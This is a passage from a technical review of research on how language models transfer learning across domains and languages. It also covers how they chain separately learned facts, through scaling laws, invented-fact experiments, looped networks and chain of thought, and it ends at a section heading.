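where L₁ is the loss on new examples from the first domain. A positive result means that the second domain helps, and a negative one means that the two compete. Both models have the same size and see the same data from the first domain, but the joint model also has to fit the second domain into its weights.

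If a model's loss on French is 2.0 when trained on French alone and 1.9 when Spanish is added, Spanish has helped French by 0.1. French may not help Spanish, or may even hinder it, so each direction needs its own measurement. Replacing some of the French text with Spanish would be a different test, because a rise in the French loss might only mean that French text is more useful than Spanish text for learning French.

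### An early law for mixed data

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and molecules written as strings of symbols. They turned everything into tokens, so that one language model could learn to predict any of it. For seven pairs of these domains, they trained models on equal amounts of each and fitted the formula

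L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A/N^α + B/(|D₁| + |D₂|)^β

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the numbers of tokens. The first term is the average loss of two separate models, each with N weights. C is the most that the two domains can help each other, and the last two terms represent competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. The domains help each other on balance when

C > A/N^α + B/(|D₁| + |D₂|)^β

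Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the two sides are equal the competition barrier. For speech and text, their formula predicted that a model with 28.35 billion weights, trained on 45.12 billion tokens, would reach it with the least compute. They then trained a model with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text models of the same size. This tested the formula on a much larger model than those used to fit it, which had at most 6.7 billion weights, but it covered only one pair of domains.

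The formula also assumes that competition shrinks towards zero, so any pair of domains with a positive C must eventually help each other, and the experiments can only determine when. The formula describes the average loss, which can fall while one of the two domains gets worse.

During training, models often improved on one domain at a time. In one model with 2.7 billion weights, the loss on speech stopped falling for about 15,000 updates. Larger models had fewer of these stalls, and Aghajanyan and colleagues think this is because they had enough capacity to learn both domains at once. Gradient interference could produce the same pattern, since Huang and colleagues found that narrow networks forget more of a rare task between examples of it.

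### What only paired examples teach

In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) varied the share of paired examples, such as images that come with their own sentence, while keeping the amount of data from each domain fixed.

In one task, a network received four handwritten digits as images and four spoken digits as audio, and had to name four digits. For example, the images might show 7, 2, 5, 8 while the audio contains 3, 1, 5, 6:

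| Position | Rule | Answer | Can unpaired examples teach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Copy the image | 7 | Yes |
| Second | Copy the audio | 1 | Yes |
| Third | Copy either, since they agree | 5 | Yes |
| Fourth | Add the two and keep the last digit | 4 | No |

An image of an 8 gives no information about the fourth answer, because all ten answers are equally likely until the spoken digit is known. A network could not learn this rule from any number of unpaired examples, so that part of the result follows from the task itself.

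The threshold was less predictable. Error on the fourth digit stayed at chance until the training data contained about 2,900 different pairs and the network had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. With ten passes through the data, the second condition requires 4,000 pairs. The threshold halved when the fourth digit made up half of the total loss instead of a quarter, as the utility rule would suggest. There are only 100 ways to combine two digits, so 2,900 pairs show each combination about 29 times. The experiment therefore measures how a network learns a rule from combinations it has already seen, and does not test it on new ones.

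The order of the examples also mattered. When all the pairs came first, the network learned to add and then forgot how while it trained on unpaired examples. When all the pairs came last, the loss on the fourth digit fell by only 0.15, compared with 0.60 when they were spread throughout training.

Ma and Narayanan found a similar threshold in a test of judging whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Some runs never rose above chance, and this was more common with fewer pairs. Extra unpaired photographs or sentences made no difference. On another test, where the question alone often reveals the answer, unpaired questions helped, and they helped more when there were more pairs. Adding 124,000 unpaired questions lowered the loss by 0.92 with 128 pairs and by 1.20 with about 4,000.

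In the law of Aghajanyan and colleagues, C is a constant, so it cannot represent any of this. Ma and Narayanan replace it with separate terms for information found in the first domain, in the second, in either, or only in the two together. They fitted several laws to runs in which less than half the data was paired, then predicted the loss when all of it was paired. Their best version was off by 3.2% on average, compared with 10.4% for the best extension of an existing law. But they tried 16 versions, and 11 of them were off by about 9 to 11%. The best ones included the threshold and a discount for unpaired data that the network could not yet use.

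These were small tasks with labelled answers. Large generative models learn by predicting the data itself, including which caption goes with which image, and Ma and Narayanan leave open whether the same thresholds apply to them. They also describe a 2025 study by Shukor and colleagues that trained 457 models on images and text. Small models did better when images and text shared a network from the first layer, but this made little difference in large models.

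### Which languages help which

Languages are easier to compare with each other than images are with speech, because every language model treats all languages as the same kind of data. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) report 774 training runs of models with 10 million to 8 billion weights.

To measure how much one language helps another, they first noted the loss that a model reached after 42 billion tokens of the target language. They then trained a second model on equal parts of both languages and counted the tokens, d₂, that it needed to reach the same loss. With d = 42 billion, the transfer score is

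(2d − d₂)/d

If the other language has no effect, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Languages with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so languages usually competed even when they shared a script, but they competed less. Sharing a language family made a smaller difference. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a common script helps because the languages can share pieces of words. This is more superficial than sharing a feature for "red".

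How much one language helped another was a poor predictor of how much it was helped in return, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi did not. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training runs, so individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern.

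They also worked out how much larger a model must be to take in more languages. If K is the number of languages and D is the amount of data in each, their formula for the loss is

L = L₀ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

They found that φ is 0.11 and ψ is −0.04. The positive φ means that a model needs more weights to cover more languages, and the negative ψ means that it needs slightly less data from each. Quadrupling the number of languages without raising the loss takes 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much data in total, which is 32% less data per language.

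Training computation is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by data, so the larger model takes about 3.8 times as much computation to train as the original. Training four separate models of the original size would take four times as much, so combining them saves little computation. But the combined model has only 1.4 times as many weights as the original, while the four separate models would have four times as many in total. Languages therefore seem to share much of what the weights store, at least under the formula's assumption that every language gets the same amount of data.

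The benefit can also disappear with more training. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-weight models that started from a multilingual model against models trained from scratch on a single language. The models with the multilingual start had a lower loss at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Learning from other languages helps most when data in the target language is scarce.

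### Code and mathematics

Much of the evidence on code comes from comparing existing models. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied 52 open models, with 70 million to 20 billion weights, whose training mixtures are public. They divided the data into eight domains, including code, mathematics, books and web text, and estimated how each domain affected results on 11 tests.

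Training on code had a large effect on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. With a full mixture of data, the part of the loss that more data can remove fell in proportion to 1/D^0.45, where D is the total number of tokens. Without code, the exponent was 0.18, so doubling the data would remove about 12% of that loss instead of 27%. Books and encyclopaedias slowed progress on programming tests.

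The estimates also suggest that mathematics helps programming more than code does. On HumanEval, mathematics raised the exponent by 1.34 per unit of its share in the mixture, and code raised it by 0.47. This is hard to take literally because the mixtures used for the 52 models vary along few independent directions. If those with more mathematics also differed in other ways, the estimate for mathematics could include the effects of those differences. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this limited variation and treat the numbers as associations.

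They also estimated whether two domains have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. The extra effect was largest for code with science and code with mathematics. To check the formula, they trained new models on the mixtures it predicted would be best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted on several tests. This is good evidence that the formula can be used to choose a mixture, but the mixtures differ in several domains at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of code.

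When the total amount of data is fixed, adding code requires removing other data, so "help" here means that code improved the model more than the data it replaced would have.

Hamidieh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which code improved mathematical and logical reasoning, and others in which mixing domains made results worse. Their own strongest effects were on programming. Many of the models were too small to solve open-ended problems, so the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer. That probability can improve even when the model still can't solve the problem.

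### From text to time series

Code and mathematics appear in the same documents as prose, but a time series, such as hourly electricity use, is only a list of measurements. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict text prepares a model to predict time series.

Researchers started with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights. They divided the range of possible measurements into 1,024 intervals, assigned each interval to an existing token, and trained the model to forecast the next values. A model with the same design that started from random weights needed about 6.8 times as many updates to reach the same forecasting error.

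Most of the advantage remained, with a ratio of 5.2, when the researchers made only small adjustments to the attention layers. The ratio fell to 2.3 when they trained only the tables that convert tokens into activations and activations into predictions. The language model therefore already had much of what it needed for forecasting, but its middle layers still had to change somewhat. The transfer went only one way, since full training on time series largely erased the model's ability to predict text.

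To look for this structure before any training on time series, Roger and colleagues gave the original language model passages from Wikipedia. They turned each passage into a curve by reducing all the model's activations at each token to one number, using the same weighted sum for every passage. They chose the sum's weights to make the curves resemble real time series. The closest matches to the curves from 1,920 passages included 686 different series. That number fell to 54 when the language model had random weights, and to 4 when random tokens replaced the text.

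On new passages, the average squared difference between a curve and its closest match was 0.72. Both had been rescaled to the same mean and spread, so this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. Choosing the best of 10,000 series makes some resemblance likely, so the comparison with random weights matters more than the number itself.

The curves also had some predictive value. The researchers took the first half of a real series, found the passage whose curve matched it best, and used the rest of that curve as a forecast. On average, the squared error was 16% lower than if they had repeated the last known value. But the forecast was better in only 37% of cases, so a minority of large gains accounts for the lower average error.

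The pretrained model may have learned faster because its gradient updates for different time series pointed in similar directions from the start. In the random model, these updates were nearly unrelated for the first 64 to 256 steps, and the loss began to fall only when they aligned. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the effect of learned structure from that of simpler properties of the starting weights.

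The researchers conclude that models transfer geometric structure from text to time series, rather than meaning. Text contains repetition, trends and sudden changes, and a model that represents these can reuse those representations for numbers. Some features responded to related patterns in both domains, such as jumps in a series and text about measurements and unit conversions. However, all the experiments used one small model and one collection of time series. The researchers also cite several studies that found little benefit from language training, and a larger 2026 study that found it helped most when the test data differed from the training data.

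### The same world or the same statistics

Different domains may share features because they describe the same world. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that models trained on very different data converge on a common representation of reality. The time-series result suggests that domains can also share features because their data have similar abstract patterns, even when their subjects differ.

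Separate models can develop similar activations without any common training data. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared three models, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language. For each pair of models, they used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, then tested it on the other half. The average correlation, after subtracting that of untrained models, rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.15 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.12 in the last. The similarity was modest, and it was greatest between English and French.

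Zada and colleagues also report that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found features shared between languages mainly in the middle layers of a multilingual model, while the early and late layers were more specific to each language.

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern, using invented pairs of languages with no words in common. Each sentence begins as one abstract symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with two more specific ones, which produces 16 words. The two languages use the same rules in the early rounds and different rules in the later ones, so a sentence and its translation share their most abstract symbols but have different words.

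A network can predict the next word by working up from the words to the abstract symbols, then back down to a word. This process differs between the two languages at the start and end but is the same in the middle. Small transformers trained on the invented languages showed the same pattern, even when each model learned only one language. The similarity grew with the amount of training data and the number of shared rules.

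A model's activations for two languages can have similar shapes without sharing features. Similarly, two maps of a town can show the same distances but have north in different places, so coordinates from one will be wrong on the other. Doshi and colleagues test for common coordinates by training a linear probe to read an abstract symbol from the activations for one language, then applying it unchanged to the other. When a model learned both languages but never saw them mixed in one sentence, the shapes became similar but the probe transferred poorly, regardless of the amount of data.

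The probe transferred when the training data included sentences that mixed the two languages. If each phrase has a probability ε of appearing in the other language, the number of training sentences needed for transfer is proportional to 1/ε. Reducing the mixing from 10% to 1% would therefore require ten times as many sentences. Real languages share names, numerals and often a script, which may provide some of the same connection.

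The letter networks of Lampinen and colleagues learned a shared code without any mixed examples, but these transformers were far wider, with 512 dimensions, and could represent more features without reusing a direction.

A rival hypothesis is that representations converge on those of language in particular. In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared 58 models of text, images and three-dimensional shapes, using a score that can change when the order of the two models is reversed. For images and text, the score was 0.577 in one order and 0.566 in the other. They interpret this difference as movement towards language. But their simulations show that a difference in how tightly representations cluster can produce such a gap by itself, and the text representations were among the most tightly clustered. They also compared finished models, so they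 did not observe any movement.

The invented languages show that shared abstract rules are enough to produce similar shapes, so similar shapes alone are weak evidence for a shared world. A shared world is still possible, because the symbols that translated sentences have in common could stand for facts about it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need data in which the rules and the world vary independently, such as two collections that have the same grammar and patterns of repetition but describe unrelated invented worlds, or two that describe the same world in very different forms.

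If transfer depends on abstract patterns, training on either member of the first pair should speed up learning of the other at least as much as in the second pair. If a common world matters as well, specific facts should also transfer within the second pair. A probe trained on sentences in one form to tell which towns lie on a river should then work on sentences about the same towns in the other form. For time series, a simpler test would be to train a model first on meaningless sequences with the same repetition and trends as text. If it then learned to forecast as quickly as Qwen did, the meaning of the text would have contributed little.

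Even when two domains describe the same world, that may not determine which items in one correspond to which items in the other. Hinton's two families, for example, have mirror-image matches. A few examples that mention members of both families would show which match is correct.

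## Chaining facts that were learned apart

Examples that combine two things matter for single facts as well as for whole domains. A language model may correctly answer who wrote *Middlemarch* and where George Eliot was born, yet fail on the two-hop question of where the author of *Middlemarch* was born. In 2023, Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap and measured it as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong despite answering both single-fact questions correctly.

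The gap appears mainly when the model has to answer in a single forward pass. If it first writes that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, it can usually finish the answer. So both facts are available, and something goes wrong between the two lookups.

### A lookup that comes too late

To work out where the author of *Middlemarch* was born, a model has to find the author before it can look up the birthplace. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, and earlier research suggests that it stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. As Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a chain can therefore fail because its facts are stored in the wrong order. The model can look up the birthplace if layer 10 supplies the author and layer 20 the birthplace, but if the order is reversed, the layer that supplies the birthplace has already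 run by the time the model finds the author.

However, storage order cannot explain a complete failure. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, so a model should answer about half of its two-hop questions. If the model stored each fact in two random places, it should answer about five in six, because a chain would fail only when both copies of the birthplace came before both copies of the author.

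Some failures do seem to come from late lookups. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments, by Biran and colleagues among others, that copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one. This gave the remaining layers another chance to use the bridge entity, and the models answered more multi-hop questions correctly.

Liu and colleagues' own results only partly fit the idea that the model looks up one fact after another. They copied activations from each layer into a separate prompt and let the model continue it, to see which names the activations contained. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the question from about layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's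 name later, between layers 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select among them. The early answer may also come from a direct association between the subject and the answer, without any chaining.

In any test that uses real facts, a model may have learned a direct association between the question and the answer, so it doesn't need to chain the facts. When Llama 3 8B knew all the separate facts, it answered 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop ones correctly, but some document in its training data may have stated an answer directly, such as where the author of *Middlemarch* was born.

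### Facts that never share a document

To exclude such shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 couples and their birthplaces. Russ, for example, is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on these facts. Each fact was in a separate document and was written in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written reasoning. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples, which had appeared only in single facts.

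The models recalled the single facts and could combine them in writing, but without writing, their accuracy on the test couples was no better than chance. The researchers could measure the loss for two of the models, and it was almost the same on the correct city as on a city taken from another question. These two models had therefore not gained even a slight preference for the right answer that accuracy could have missed.

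Balesni and colleagues then tried to repair the chain. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, which put the facts in the right order. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions, but accuracy stayed near chance. In another experiment, they added a loss that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in layer 10 while it processed the question. The model learned to do this for the couples in training but not for new ones. The researchers acknowledge that the added loss did not itself encourage the model to use the spouse's name in a further lookup.

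Accuracy rose above chance when the marriage and the birthplace were in the same training document. This result may not involve chaining, although it looks like the clearest success. When a document mentions Russ and then Showing, training links the two names directly, so the model can answer without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues offer this explanation in their own paper. They placed the facts in logical order because language models that learn "A is B" often cannot recall A when given B.

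The model also did better than chance when the prompt contained both facts among facts about ten other couples. In that case it didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights, and its attention layers could use both sentences at once.

Models sometimes struggle to chain facts even when the prompt states them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion weights from scratch, mostly on a trillion tokens of web text. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. All the models scored within about five points of that except the 8-billion-weight transformers, which scored about 50%. Those transformers lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text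 separated the statements. The same models were almost perfect at reporting a birth year that the prompt stated directly.

Llama 3 8B is no larger than the biggest of these models, but it was trained on about 15 times as much text and then trained further to follow instructions. Either could explain its better results when the facts were in the prompt, and so could differences between the two tests.

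### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues also combined invented facts with real ones. For example, they taught Llama that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts without writing out intermediate steps.

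The model had learned only 65% of the real facts, so it could have scored roughly 65% at most by chaining. It scored a little under a third of that. No document could have linked a fictional woman to Odersky. In one of the published examples, the woman's common Finnish surname hints at her country of birth, Finland, but a surname gives no clue to a favourite programming language.

The first version of the paper, titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, stressed in its abstract that models "completely fail" at chaining separately learned facts. The revised version concludes that language models can chain facts in a single pass, and warns that both successes and failures may depend on how researchers set up the test.

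Results on purely real facts are just as uneven. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training data, then measured how often models could chain facts they knew separately. The best models succeeded 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Larger models tended to do better, though the gain also depended on the type of bridge entity.

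These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The difference between countries and years is more informative, because the same models produced both results. They had enough layers to complete one kind of chain, so a general shortage of layers cannot explain why they failed at the other.

### The fact that needs practice

One possible explanation is that a model represents the bridge entity differently in each lookup. George Eliot is the result of the first lookup and the starting point of the second. When the model learns who wrote *Middlemarch*, training shapes its representation of her so that it can output her name. When it learns where George Eliot was born, her name is already in the input text. The model can learn both facts without being able to start the second lookup from the representation it uses to output her name.

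In 2024, Wang and colleagues showed that a small transformer trained from scratch can learn to chain facts in a single pass if training continues long after it has memorized its examples. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*. Their network learned to form new chains from facts that had already appeared in other chains, but it never learned to chain facts it had seen only on their own, even after millions of updates.

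Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, worked out which of the two facts causes the trouble. They created 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 single facts about them, and trained an eight-layer network on all of these facts. They used 95% of the facts to build 273,600 two-hop training examples, so each of them served as the second step in about seven examples on average. The other 5% appeared only alone. The researchers then tested new chains of every type, first in an ordinary network and then in a looped one, which runs the same layers twice:

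| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in chains | Seen in chains | About 100% | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Seen in chains | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Seen in chains | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network could not finish a chain with a fact that it had never used in one, although it could start with such a fact. When the network is asked only for George Eliot's birthplace, it has already found Warwickshire by layer 5, and the remaining layers just convert this result into an output. The researchers confirmed that a simple linear formula could predict the final activations from those at layer 5 almost perfectly. In the *Middlemarch* question, the network has only reached George Eliot by layer 5, so the later layers have to look up her birthplace. If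 that fact appeared in training only in single questions, the later layers never had to look it up.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this account. They trained the later layers directly on the facts that had appeared only alone, using the activations for an entity and a relation as input instead of words. Accuracy on the failing chains rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop examples.

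The looped network instead solves the problem by sharing weights between its top four layers and its bottom four, so the second pass can look up any fact that the first can. Sharing weights also pushes the network to represent a bridge entity similarly whether it read the name or worked it out, and the cosine similarity between the two representations rose from about zero to 0.81. On chains built from real facts in ordinary sentences, a looped network of the same type was right 79% of the time when only the second fact was absent from the training chains, and 66% when both were.

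*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) examines this change of role in longer chains. As the network moves between bridge entities, structure for the next one builds up while structure for the current one is still present.

Zhang and colleagues' result fits most of what happened in the larger models. Hay's birthplace had never been the second step of a chain, and Llama could not use it. Scala is a real programming language, and ordinary text contains many sentences about its creator that describe the language indirectly instead of naming it. Text often refers to countries this way too, as in "the capital of the country where she was born", but seldom to years. The result would also explain why putting facts in the right layers was not enough, since the model could still have represented Hay differently as a word and as the result of a lookup.

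This is an inference across very different experiments. Nobody knows how often each real fact in a chain appeared in Llama's training data. The fine-tuning data also did less to encourage a general method, because each demonstrated couple came with only one two-hop fact, which the model could memorize. A more direct test would train a large model on several chains that start from people such as Hay's employer or sister and have Hay's birthplace as the second step. It would then test the model on a chain that starts from her husband, who had appeared in only a single fact during training.

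### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would teach chaining from the start. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, they wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy. All the biographies appeared in training as single facts. One group of people also appeared in compositional text, which connected a person to a friend's attributes. The other group did not appear in such text, and people had friends only within their own group.

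They tested nine kinds of extra text with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights that they trained from scratch. Some kinds named the friend and others left the friend unnamed. Some used sentences and others used triples, a bare format that lists a subject, a relation and an object. After training, they fine-tuned the model on questions about 75% of the exposed group and tested it on the rest of that group and on the held-out people. Five of the nine kinds show the pattern:

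| Extra text | Exposed: one fact | Exposed: two hops | Held out: one fact | Held out: two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences, friend named | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences, friend unnamed | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Two-hop triples, friend unnamed | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| All four two-hop forms | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

For the held-out people, no kind of text raised two-hop accuracy above about 2%. The often-quoted contrast between 97% on single facts and 1% on two hops comes from models that had seen no two-hop text. In the other conditions, accuracy on the held-out people's single facts ranged from 37% to 89%, so the model may have failed some two-hop questions only because it did not know the facts. At 40% accuracy per fact, it would know both facts in only about 16% of chains. At 82%, it would know both in about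 67%, so a two-hop score of 1% would be much stronger evidence that it could not combine facts it knew.

The strongest comparison comes from a second model of the same size with a Llama-like design. With two-hop triples that left the friend unnamed, it scored 99% on single facts about the held-out people but 1% on two-hop questions about them, compared with 77% on two-hop questions about exposed people.

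Even the correct answers may not come from chaining facts. When a text gives the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend, the model can store that birthday as another fact about the person. This would explain why text that named the friend did not help on its own, and why accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1 to 2% for everyone. A model that had learned to use the result of one lookup in another should have answered at least some of those questions. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the extra text taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable method.

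They conclude more broadly that exposure to compositional text is necessary for chaining facts in a single pass. The experiment cannot show whether the person's exposure or the friend's matters, because the friends of held-out people were also held out. Both facts in each of these chains had therefore appeared only alone, and Zhang and colleagues' network also failed on such pairs. If the second fact is the one that must appear in compositional text, the result might have been different for a held-out person with an exposed friend.

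### From small models to large ones

Karmim and colleagues argue that larger models would not change the result, because extra weights cannot replace a missing training signal. They compared models with 124, 354 and 774 million weights, and all three scored 1% on two-hop questions about the held-out people and 93 or 94% on single facts. The sixfold increase in size did not help when training included no extra two-hop text, but the comparison leaves open whether a larger model would learn a more general method from the two-hop text that helped the exposed group.

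They also cite Press and colleagues' finding that the compositionality gap persists in models of up to 175 billion weights. This is weak evidence that models of every size fail at two-hop questions, because a model can answer many of them correctly and still show a gap.

Llama's success in combining invented facts with real ones is more direct evidence against the general claim. The fictional woman appeared only in single facts during fine-tuning, like a held-out person, yet the model could sometimes connect her to the creator of her favourite language. Llama had about ten times as many weights as the largest GPT-2 model and had learned from far more varied text, and either difference might have mattered. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not, so a large model might also learn to chain facts from the scattered examples of chaining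 in ordinary text.

However, Llama and GPT-4o, which are much larger than any GPT-2 model, failed completely when both facts were invented. Size and varied text were not enough to make every newly learned fact available for chaining. The simplest way to reconcile these results is that large models have learned to chain through many familiar entities, but cannot chain through a new bridge entity that has appeared only in single facts.

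### Writing the middle step down

Chain of thought avoids the problem by having the model write out the bridge entity. Once the model has written "George Eliot", the name enters at the first layer, and the model can look up her birthplace as it would if asked for it directly. The model runs through all its layers again after each written step, so the order in which the layers store the facts no longer matters either.

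Yao and colleagues trained a network to output the bridge entity before the answer, using the same sizes as Zhang and colleagues (2,000 entities, 200 relations and eight layers). It reached almost perfect accuracy on new chains of practised facts within about 4,000 updates, while the network without written steps needed far longer. It also improved substantially on chains of facts that had appeared only alone.

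On chains of practised facts, the bridge entity was readable inside the trained network from layer 3 with written steps and from layer 5 without them. Yao and colleagues suggest that reading it earlier leaves more layers for the second lookup. Even a two-layer network could learn the task when it wrote the bridge entity down.

The comparison is unequal because training with written steps tells the network what the bridge entity is and gives it an additional forward pass at test time. The result can be described as the network learning two single lookups and a format for joining them, which is simpler than Yao and colleagues' description of it as learning how to think. They also ran the trained layers twice over a question with a blank in place of the bridge entity, and the network could still find the answer. This is close to what the looped networks do, and it suggests that the second run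 matters more than writing out the bridge entity.

The harm from errors in the written steps depended on where the errors were. Wrong final answers after a correct bridge entity left the network largely unaffected when they appeared in fewer than about 20% of the training examples. Examples with both the bridge entity and the answer wrong did much more damage, even at rates of only 5 to 10%.

Some methods try to get the same benefit without writing out the steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a model that is trained on intermediate steps but carries them forward internally. On two-hop questions, it came close to the accuracy of chain of thought. When the fine-tuning data contained all the necessary facts, it beat other methods that don't write out their reasoning by more than 20%. Training a model on the middle step can therefore help, although a similar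 signal did not help Llama. One likely reason is that the successful model had further steps in which to use the result.

Reinforcement learning changes how often a model writes a useful chain. In the form developers commonly use for reasoning, the model makes many attempts at a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it finds the right chain in 1% of attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success. If it finds the right chain once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, and the model learns nothing from most batches.

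Researchers still dispute how much reinforcement learning adds beyond reliability. Allen-Zhu cites evidence that it mainly strengthens reasoning a model could already do, but also evidence that prolonged training can extend the range of reasoning a model can do. Allen-Zhu and Li found earlier that models could recall stored facts but struggled even to compare or classify them without first writing them down. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, well before a model has read a trillion tokens. This advice was not tested on any of the 64 models. Karmim and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of examples would matter, since training on extra chains about some people did not help models chain facts about the others.

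### Connections that nobody asks for

Even a model that chains facts well in writing needs something to prompt it to start. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, having memorized so much of human knowledge, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel suggested that a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites a joking answer from 2023 that the models had made such connections but nobody had asked them, and adds that this had since become less clear.

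The two-hop experiments partly explain why models can miss new connections between facts. If a connection is new, no document has stated it, and its two facts may never have appeared together. The fine-tuned models failed under this condition when they answered without writing out their reasoning. But they succeeded when they wrote it out, so single-pass failures cannot fully explain why a model that can reason at length would miss such connections.

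A two-hop question also gives the model a starting point, Russ, and the steps to follow, which are to find his spouse and then her birthplace. A scientist looking for a cure has no such instructions. A million facts can form about 500 billion pairs, most of them worthless, and a model that spent one second on each pair would need about 16,000 years to examine them all.

*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, contrasts language models with people. A model's weights are fixed after training, so it cannot learn from its own attempts, and it runs only when prompted. People keep making connections during breaks between tasks and even in their sleep. Gwern proposes a background process that repeatedly draws two concepts from memory, prompts a model to look for a connection, and has a critic score the result. The process would store the best ideas for use in later combinations.

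Gwern expects this to be expensive and suggests an upper bound of about 20 times the ordinary cost of using a model, based loosely on human thought, but also mentions a factor of 100. Neither figure comes from an experiment. Searching only among related concepts would be cheaper, but Gwern suspects the most valuable connections may be between distant ones. The proposal relies on a critic that can recognise a good idea more easily than the generator can produce one. This is plausible for a mathematical proof, which a program can check, but much less so for a cure, which needs a clinical trial.

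If models miss connections because nobody asks about them, then naming the right pair of subjects should often be enough for a model to find the connection. If they instead have trouble combining facts they learned apart, naming the subjects should help much less than stating both facts in the prompt. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the two prompts on connections first published after the model's training data ended.

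Patel's question and Gwern's essay describe an earlier generation of chatbots, and a single verified discovery by a later model would overturn their premise. Such a discovery would not show that the model can chain stored facts in one pass, because the model might have reasoned in writing for hours, searched the literature or tested thousands of candidates. It also would not show that the model noticed the connection unprompted, since researchers may have chosen the problem and supplied the decisive facts. Telling these cases apart would require the full prompt, the model's written reasoning and a search of its training data for any document that already contained the connection.

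## How combination is measured in trained models

A model may answer correctly by combining two features, recalling a stored association or using a shortcut. To tell these apart, researchers test models on combinations absent from training and examine or alter the activations that produce the answers. Each method supports a narrower conclusion than readers might draw from its scores.

### Scores on held-out combinations

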